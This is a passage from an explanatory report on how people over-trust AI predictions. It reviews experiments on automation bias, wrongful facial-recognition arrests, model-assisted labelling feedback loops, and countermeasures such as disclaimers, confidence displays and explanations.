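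Only the aircraft-identification task compared a machine with a person, and the source of the advice made little difference. Participants in the young public group changed their answers about one percentage point more often for the AI than for the human analyst, and the cadets less than half a point more often. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they do not directly measure how much more a machine's mistakes mislead people than a human's. In the full public survey of 9,000 adults, which was much more likely to detect a small effect, people switched significantly more often for the AI, especially when they had read that it was thoroughly tested.

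## How non-expert users come to accept predictions as fact

Most people who use predictions lack the training and the other evidence that pilots and doctors can draw on. Someone who asks a phone app about a mushroom, or a chatbot about a tenancy dispute, usually doesn't know the answer, so they have to judge the prediction by how it looks and how well the system seems to have done before.

### How an estimate loses its uncertainty

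Suppose the charity puts its ten-animal classifier into a phone app, and a resident submits a blurred photograph. The model gives fox a probability of 0.46 and dog 0.41, and divides the rest among the other eight animals. The app displays only the most probable class, "Fox", so the resident cannot see that dog came close, or that the model gave more than half the probability to other animals. A clear photograph with a fox probability of 0.99 would have produced the same screen.

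Showing the confidence score helps, but it can also mislead. "Fox, 97.3%" looks like a measurement, and the decimal place suggests that someone has checked the system to a tenth of a percentage point. In fact, the digit comes from the softmax formula, whose output can be printed to any number of decimal places. To measure an accuracy near 97% to within 0.3 points, the charity would need about 12,000 test photographs. Its 2,000 give a margin of about 0.7 points, and that is for the average accuracy over all photographs, scored against labels that may be wrong.

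Chatbots usually don't give a confidence score with their answers. A model that gives 1912 only a slightly higher probability than 1921 may write "The bridge opened in 1912" in the same tone it would use if the date were almost certain. People who don't know a date tend to hesitate or stay vague, so fluency and specific detail are fair evidence that a human writer knows it. Language models write fluently either way, so judging their answers by the same signs is less reliable.

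Users who cannot check an answer also come to overestimate a system's accuracy as they use it. If an app identifies 20 plants for a gardener and gets 16 right, but the gardener notices only one of the four mistakes, the app appears to be right 95% of the time instead of 80%. Even a gardener who could check every answer would learn little from a short run of successes, since an app with 80% accuracy gets its first five answers right about a third of the time.

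### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence in them. The researchers used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and short trivia questions, and recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer. For the trivia, they got this probability by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, saw the question and the model's explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The paper illustrates the possible gap with an invented case in which the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

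Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models open with wording that matched the models' confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, which suggests that the usual wording caused part of the error.

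UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, describes two gaps in its summary of the study. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives an average probability of 80% to its right answers and 50% to its wrong ones, while a reader gives 85% to both. Telling the reader to be more sceptical might lower the 85% to a realistic level, but the reader still wouldn't know which answers to check.

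The participants' overestimate of the models' accuracy may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels, although low confidence was rare in the full set of multiple-choice questions. The models were therefore right on only 50% to 63% of the questions in the experiment, which was probably a harder mix than most people ask. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident for that reason alone. This doesn't affect the result about length. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also old by now.

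### Wrong recommendations that people could have caught

Users can sometimes check a prediction with their own eyes. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell apart similar-looking animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions, participants saw a real recommendation from an image-recognition model. The researchers chose these questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

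| Task | No recommendation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 58.7 | 90.7 | 21.9 |
| Larger crowd | 71.9 | 90.4 | 35.4 |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points on both tasks. On the crowd task, most people would have been right without help, so many of them must have given up a correct judgement.

These people had reason to consider the model's predictions. In tests on similar images, the models were right 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the subtask, rather than 50%. If participants had reacted the same way to a model that was right 80% of the time, they would have answered about 77% of the animal questions and 79% of the crowd questions correctly, which is better than they did alone on either task.

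Participants made little use of warning signs. Some of the wrong recommendations came with a dark or blurred photograph, or with very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two animals. Participants rejected 28% of these on the animal task, compared with 15% of the other wrong recommendations. On the crowd task, the figures were 41% and 30%. Participants evidently noticed something wrong, but they still followed most of these recommendations.

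Suresh and colleagues also offered short videos about the training data, the type of model, its accuracy on similar images and its output for the current question. Participants who had to watch all four agreed with the model more often, by 8 points on the crowd task and by a statistically insignificant 3.7 points on the animal task. The videos did not help them reject wrong recommendations. Participants who knew less mathematics tended to agree with the model more when they watched a video showing its very low probabilities, while those who knew more mathematics and machine learning tended to agree less. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible because people need to know how to interpret a low probability to recognize it as a warning.

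Participants also had trouble judging their own knowledge. More low scorers on the researchers' machine-learning quiz called themselves experts than medium or high scorers did. The 19 people who scored well in both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most groups, but still followed many of them. The researchers did not pay for correct answers, so participants had little reason to try hard.

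### A chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave's preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) tested the same kind of deference with a chatbot and puzzles that participants could solve by reasoning. Its three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Each participant was given seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

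Participants with access to the GPT-4o chatbot could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, a separate group had no chatbot. In the third, half of the 450 participants could earn a small payment for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

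| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, a chatbot with the right answer raised accuracy by 25 points, and one with a wrong answer lowered it by 14 (the abstract gives 15). These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

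The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were always ones that people are tempted to give anyway. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were also wrong. Comparing the two groups measures harm better. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it did about 5 points better overall than people without it. On these figures, a chatbot would help on average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time.

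Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. But they also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so wrong answers from the chatbot now lowered their scores by 19 points instead of 12. At those rates, the chatbot would have to be right more than 53% of the time for people to do better with it than without it.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and those without it at 65. The chatbot group's accuracy was only about 5 points higher, and people who had seen more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People were still more often right when they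 felt more confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, which would raise a rate of 80%, for example, to about 93%. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test followed far fewer wrong answers, but the second experiment did not reproduce this. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less in the first experiment, but once they opened it, they followed wrong answers about as often as anyone else.

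A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles whether or not they had the chatbot, but time pressure did not clearly change how often they accepted wrong answers rather than right ones. Haste therefore does not seem to explain most of the deference in these experiments.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI affects people's decision to decline to answer when they have no good answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle or the car a character drives. They could always reply that they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

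The researchers picked details that few people describe in writing, so that a language model would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. When it was asked what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, its output was a 2007 Fiat 500, along with a claim that the car reflects her practical character. The correct answer is a 2008 Toyota Aygo.

In Experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in Experiment 4 it appeared automatically. In Experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". The table gives percentages of all questions without and with access to the AI.

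| Experiment | "I don't know" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36 → 6 | no figure |
| 1b | 44 → 3 | no figure |
| 2, no payment | 17 → 1 | 28 → 10 |
| 2, payment | 21 → 2 | 33 → 17 |
| 3, no payment | 32 → 2 | 28 → 11 |
| 3, payment | 41 → 8 | 27 → 16 |
| 4, no payment | 35 → 1 | 27 → 7 |
| 4, payment | 39 → 7 | 27 → 14 |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without payment, they were right only about a third as often as people who had no AI, so the AI's answers must also have replaced some correct answers that participants had or would have worked out.

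The confidence ratings, which only Experiment 2 collected, are better evidence that people believed the AI than the fall in "I don't know" answers. That fall could also reflect guessing, because a wrong answer carried no penalty in the unpaid experiments and it made sense to enter the AI's suggestion. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without the AI and 76 for people with it, although those with it got only 10% of the questions right. People who were only guessing would have had no reason to report such high confidence.

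Under the payment rule for the paid groups, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In Experiment 3, people without the AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which would have lost them about 3 cents over the six questions. People with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, which would have lost them about 36 cents, while leaving every answer blank would have cost them nothing.

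Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Experiment 3, for example, payment raised the rate from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it, and the difference between these 9-point and 6-point increases could easily be due to chance. This conclusion depends partly on measuring the change in percentage points, since the rate quadrupled with the AI but rose by just over a quarter without it.

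Paying people who had the AI made them more accurate, by 5 to 7 points in each experiment. When they could choose whether to see the AI's answer, paid participants asked for it somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3). In Experiment 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the answer, so the improvement must have come from ignoring it more often. People could evidently resist the advice when they had a reason to, but 10 cents a question was not enough to bring the rate of "I don't know" responses back to its usual level.

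These results cannot show how accurate people are with a chatbot in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to make a weak model fail. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the one about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others. A participant using one of those models might well have done better by following its answers.

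The experiments also do not show whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, in which case accepting its answer would often be an improvement. Participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to draw wrong answers from the AI. Many had presumably received good answers from chatbots before and had some reason to expect more. All six questions were about films, the payments were small, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. The study does show that fluent answers can lead people to stop admitting ignorance even when those answers are nearly always wrong, and that people feel surer as a result.

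### Trust based on labels and on recent results

Some designers hope that users will judge a system better if they can see the data behind it. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested this with 430 people and a website that supposedly read emotions from faces but had no actual AI behind it. Participants read that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 training images, then saw a small sample of the labelled faces. Half of the participants saw only correct labels, while for the rest 50% of the labels were wrong, with happy faces marked "sad" and sad faces marked "happy".

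Participants who saw only correct labels rated the training data about 3 points more credible on a seven-point scale. Participants who found the data more credible also trusted the system more and were more willing to act on its output. This pattern held whether they had watched someone else label faces or had labelled some themselves.

It is reasonable to trust a model more after seeing correctly labelled examples from its training data, since better labels tend to produce better models. But a small sample is weak evidence about the labels in a dataset of 10,000 images. If 10% of the labels are wrong, ten picked at random will all be correct about 35% of the time, and a company can choose which ones to display. Viewers who make the same mistake as the labellers, such as taking a Shiba Inu for a fox, also won't notice the error.

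Chen and Sundar then showed some participants four results from the supposed AI. In one version, it classified both White faces correctly and both Black faces wrongly. Among participants who saw this version, those who found the training data credible no longer judged the system more competent. The paper's abstract reports that credible data did not increase trust when the system showed bias, but this is true only of perceived competence. People who found the data credible still felt warmer towards the biased system and were more willing to follow its advice. Participants reported these attitudes in a questionnaire, and their average willingness was low, at 3.1 out of 7.

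The order of a system's successes and failures also affects how much people trust it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI's classifications of 14 images. Some saw no mistakes, while the others saw the AI flag one harmless image as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious this mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

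Trust was lowest, averaging 2.7 out of 5, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.4 when a minor mistake came last. The clear differences between individual conditions were all in the military setting, where a serious final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. The result is only suggestive, because the combined effect of timing and seriousness was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out participants who saw no mistakes.

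The seriousness of a mistake is a good reason to trust a system less, but its timing usually is not. Every participant who saw a mistake saw 13 correct verdicts out of 14, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 66% and more than 99%. Some participants who saw the mistake first had changed their minds by the end. One wrote that the system went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging a demonstration to end on a run of successes.

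### The facial-recognition arrests

In an institution, an official may also record the estimate as a finding. Police facial-recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database, such as a state's driving-licence photographs, and returns a list of the most similar faces with a score for each. The score measures how alike the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

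When a face database is large, even a person with a very high match score may be unlikely to be the culprit. Suppose the database holds 10 million faces, and one innocent person in a million resembles the culprit closely enough to get a very high score. About ten innocent people will then get one. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as highly, each of these 11 people has about a 9% chance of being the culprit, without other evidence. If the culprit is not in the database, all the high scores belong to innocent people.

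In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2020 that an examiner at the Michigan State Police put a still from the shop's security video into the state's facial-recognition system. The system ran two algorithms and displayed a row of possible matches from each, with scores. The examiner sent the Detroit police a report naming one of the matches, Robert Williams, whose driving-licence photograph was in the database. The report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead, not a positive identification, and did not justify an arrest.

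Detectives could have looked for a witness to the theft, phone location data or fingerprints. Instead they showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. She picked Williams. Her choice mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared him with the same video, so a lookalike would probably pass both tests.

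In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still next to his face to show he was not the man in it, and one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Other police forces have made similar mistakes. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after facial-recognition matches. In several of these cases, officers had not taken basic steps such as checking an alibi. The newspaper also found one police report that described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match" and another that said the software had identified a suspect "immediately and unquestionably". An error rate cannot be calculated from these cases because many forces do not disclose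 how often they use the software or how many of its matches are right.

The record can also leave out the software. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over handbags that someone had bought with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state Reid said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The lead had come from a facial-recognition search, but the detective's sworn statement to the judge attributed the identification to a "credible source". A judge could not tell from that phrase that the source was a computer program, and so had no reason to ask which other faces it had returned.

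## How accepted predictions become new labels

Neither the charity's record of the stray dog nor the sworn statement in the Reid case mentioned the software that had supplied the answer. The same omission can happen on a much larger scale when a project uses a model to speed up labelling. In pre-annotation, a model predicts a label for each item and a person accepts or corrects it. The project stores the result as ground truth, and the next model trains on it. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), pre-annotation can cut weeks of labelling to days, and the reviewed labels can be more accurate than the model's own. Test labels can be made this way too. Fang and colleagues write that one common way to get reference labels for a research project is to have a strong language model draft them and people check them.

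### The same number of errors in different places

Suppose a charity's annotators label 1,000 photographs unaided and make 80 scattered errors. The charity then repeats the job with suggestions from a model that is wrong on 100 of the photographs. The annotators accept the 900 right suggestions and 80 of the wrong ones, and correct the other 20. Both datasets contain 80 wrong labels, so a manager who compared error rates would see no difference.

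But a new model would learn different things from them. Suppose the 100 photographs all show dogs at dusk, which the old model takes for foxes. Unaided annotators mislabel about eight of them, so 92 still have the label "dog". With suggestions, 80 have the label "fox". A model that matches the label frequencies will answer "dog" with 92% confidence after training on the unaided labels, and "fox" with 80% confidence after training on the assisted ones. The suggestions have replaced random errors with a systematic one, which a model can learn as a rule. (A model treats similar pictures similarly, so its mistakes tend to cluster like this.)

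Extra annotators reduce errors when people make occasional, independent mistakes, but increase them when most people accept the same wrong suggestion. If three unaided people each mislabel 8% of yes-or-no questions independently, their majority vote is wrong about 1.8% of the time. If three people each see the same wrong suggestion and each accept it 80% of the time, their majority vote is wrong on about 90 of the 100 photographs, compared with 80 for one person. Their answers would also match most of the time, and Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can overstate quality when everyone sees the same suggestions. They cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that people's errors were more systematic with pre-annotation than without it.

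The old model would also look more accurate than it is. It matches 980 of the 1,000 assisted labels, so it would score 98% in a test against them, although its true accuracy is 90%. It would score about 83% against the unaided labels.

This depends on how many wrong suggestions people accept. If the annotators had accepted only 20 of the 100, the assisted dataset would contain a quarter as many errors as the unaided one, and the charity would be right to prefer it.

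### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

Beck and colleagues measured how often people accepted suggested values in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a suggestion, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

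The experiment varied three conditions at random. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

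Participants caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of values that broke the definitions in the instructions. The mistakes they missed were mostly those that took some understanding to spot, so if the reviewed labels were used to train a model, the training data would contain few typing errors but many misapplied definitions. Participants also introduced an error on one table where the suggestion was right. Recognising that it was right required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

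Participants who had to enter a replacement value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, the result Beck and colleagues stress in their abstract, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this small advantage disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions, without making their judgement worse. More of the model's output would still enter the dataset unchanged.

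Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken a survey of attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, people with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, and few projects would use such a poor model. If the model were right 90% of the time, sceptics would have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject, so their advantage might disappear.

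Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. The participants were also paid online workers, who may have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own field. This is a good reason not to apply the 31% figure to radiologists, but it matters less for labelling projects that hire the same kind of online worker.

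### Suggestions on ambiguous texts

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, tested suggestions where people are least sure of their own answers. They asked 108 people in the UK whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. The phrases came from people describing what they wanted to buy, so the researchers knew the right answers without needing an annotator's opinion. Twenty phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

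On the ambiguous phrases, the group without suggestions chose the correct label 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the group shown correct suggestions and 42% for the group shown wrong ones. The seven-point gain could be due to chance, but the 27-point loss was far too large for that. At these rates, suggestions on ambiguous phrases would have to be correct about 79% of the time to do more good than harm, and models tend to be least accurate on ambiguous items.

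Of the people who saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced them. Some were probably right, but the group was 27 points less accurate than people who saw no suggestions. A project therefore can't find out which labels came from the model by asking its annotators afterwards.

### Bias that remains after the model is gone

People can also carry a model's mistakes into work they do without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 pictures and the wrong answer for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

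In the second experiment, with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these pictures, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. The effect also appeared in new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others.

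The effect was stronger in the third experiment. Participants who started with the AI's advice misclassified 37% of the critical pictures with it and 33% after it was removed. Another group did the task in the opposite order. They classified 93% of these pictures correctly on their own but misclassified 37% with the AI's advice, so being able to do the task unaided did not protect them. About 81% of the experiment's participants reported noticing mistakes in the AI's advice.

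Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found the effect again with 243 new participants. After the AI was gone, people who had used it without any warning about its errors misclassified 24% of the critical pictures, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The same two researchers ran both studies. The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one in a task that took about 13 minutes, so the experiments show that the bias lasts for minutes but not whether it lasts for weeks. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues that hints at a longer effect. A group of clinicians in that study changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

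### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants saw 12 faces at a time for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers called 65% of new sets "more sad".

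Another 50 people then worked with the classifier. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. In earlier practice without the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last block with it, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and were not simply copying its answers.

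Glickman and Sharot traced the jump from 53% to 65% to inconsistent labels. When they trained the classifier on accurate labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also three percentage points. They then used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and the classifier answered "more sad" every time. The ideal output for such labels is a probability of 0.53 for every picture, which makes "more sad" the more likely answer. The participants' own labels, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these extremes.

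The researchers also showed some participants other people's answers instead of the classifier's, and told some participants the wrong source. Most studies of automation bias lack this comparison. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the one they were shown disagreed with it.

| Actual source | Described as AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33% | 17% |
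| Another person | 32% | 11% |

Calling the source an AI doubled or nearly tripled the rate of switching, whether the answer came from an AI or a human. In the aircraft-identification task, however, the source made little difference. The two tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. People who knew they were seeing human answers did not become more biased over time.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one round of the loop. They did not train a second classifier on the answers of people who had reached 61%, so further growth is untested. The loop can also improve people's judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots were going right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one did, although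 the measured influence was the same.

### Predictions that decide what gets recorded

In predictive policing, software estimates where crime is likely, and the police send more patrols there. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers happened to record 55 offences in one and 45 in the other. The software ranks the first district higher, so the police send 70% of their patrols there. If officers record offences mainly where they patrol, next year's figures could be close to 70 and 30, and the first district will appear to have more than twice as much crime. Even if every entry is accurate, the records miss offences that no officer was there to record. This error should be smaller for crimes such as burglary, which victims report wherever the patrols are.

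Language models can lose information in a similar way when they train on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose one in 1,000 human-written sentences mentions a rare disease, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If developers replace the human text with 1,000 sentences from the model, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences could not learn about the disease, and neither could later models trained only on its output. Real collections are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse, and have found that keeping the original data limits the damage. Here, adding the model's sentences to the human text would keep the disease in the data, though mentions of it might become rarer.

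### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy is blind labelling, in which annotators don't see the model's prediction or any earlier label. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how this can change a result. In the study, 51 secondary-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, with and without help from an AI trained on that collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the old labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. Against the new grades, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

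Part of the original gain may therefore have come from students agreeing with errors that the AI and the old labels shared. But the new grades are also far from certain. The three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images, and judged 23 of the 50 borderline, which left only 27 for the main comparison. Anyone who answered "arthritis" for all 27 would have scored 78%.

A project can label just a sample blind. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, the charity could have annotators relabel a random 200 without seeing the model's suggestions. About 16 of these would have a wrong label that an earlier annotator had accepted from the model, and the blind annotators would dispute about 15 of them. They would also make about 15 mistakes of their own on the other photographs. Nearly all the disputes over the model's errors would concern dogs at dusk, and the charity would find the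 problem from that pattern. It should choose annotators who have not worked with the model, because Vicente and Matute's participants kept repeating an AI's mistakes after its advice stopped.

Recording where each label came from makes such checks easier to target. For each label, a project can store which model version made a suggestion, whether the annotator saw it before deciding, and whether the annotator changed it. Fang and colleagues recommend recording the model version and the prompt, and keeping reference labels strictly apart from training data. These records keep developers from counting an accepted suggestion as independent confirmation of the model. They don't identify the wrong labels, because 980 of the 1,000 assisted labels match the suggestion and 900 of those are right.

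Blind annotators can still share a misconception with the model, so the strongest check is an outcome that depends on neither. Papenmeier and colleagues had such an outcome, because the people who wrote the phrases knew what they wanted to buy. A hospital can compare X-ray labels with what surgeons later find, and a police force can compare its records with surveys of residents about crimes they have experienced. But the prediction must not determine who gets checked. If doctors order a biopsy only for patients the model flags, they will discover its false alarms but not the cancers it missed. The hospital would also have to follow up a random sample of the patients it did not flag to find those cancers.

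## What reduces over-reliance

An organisation that wants people to catch a model's mistakes can warn them, change what the screen shows or change the order in which they work. Making people more sceptical is easy, but they need to be more sceptical specifically of the model's wrong answers. When a model is usually right, general distrust mostly leads people to reject correct answers.

Researchers therefore look at cases in which a person's first answer differs from the advice. They measure how often people switch when the advice is better and how often they keep their own answer when that is better. A countermeasure that raises the second rate by lowering the first has only made people less likely to take advice, whether it is good or bad.

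### Disclaimers and training

The easiest countermeasure to add is a line on the screen telling users to check the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a line with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice of randomly varying quality, and answered again, with a bonus for accurate answers.

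One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a disclaimer. A third group saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw advice that pointed towards an answer without stating it.

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people relied less on advice overall, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. The unstated answers helped people keep good answers of their own on both tasks, but took significantly longer to work through. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

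The evidence that the disclaimer works comes from two logic questions. The participants were also seeing it for the first time, whereas regular chatbot users may see the same line under every answer and stop reading it.

Students who were warned before the 1999 flight task still followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, and physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial were still susceptible to over-reliance despite AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they receive AI training, but a doctor can learn to ask a chatbot better questions without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

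### Showing confidence

Confidence displays are meant to get people to check the answers most likely to be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which such displays helped, including a 2024 study where hedges such as "I'm not sure but..." reduced over-reliance on a language model.

The display is only as reliable as the confidence scores it shows. Suppose the charity's classifier makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 photographs. Fifty are among 110 blurred pictures, which it labels with about 55% confidence. The other ten are Shiba Inus that it calls foxes with 97% confidence. A volunteer who checks every answer below 80% will look at all the blurred pictures and none of these Shiba Inus. Without the display, a volunteer who checked one answer in five at random would look at about ten of the blurred mistakes and two of the Shiba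 Inus.

The display therefore helps a great deal with mistakes on unclear pictures, but it makes mistakes caused by systematically wrong labels harder to find. Recalibrating the model on the same labels would not help, so the charity would have to correct the labels first.

Highlighting uncertain words can also mislead, because a language model's uncertainty about the next word is not the same as uncertainty about a fact. The model may give "opened" and "was completed" similar probabilities and then write the wrong year with a probability near 1, so the highlighting would mark the harmless choice of verb and miss the error. Bo and colleagues note that users need to understand this difference to interpret the highlights.

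### Explanations

If a system gives reasons for its answer, the user may notice when the reasons are bad. Early experiments don't establish this, although people who saw explanations were more accurate than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI and its explanations 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

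Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their experiments, 1,626 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered LSAT questions. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave an argument for an LSAT answer.

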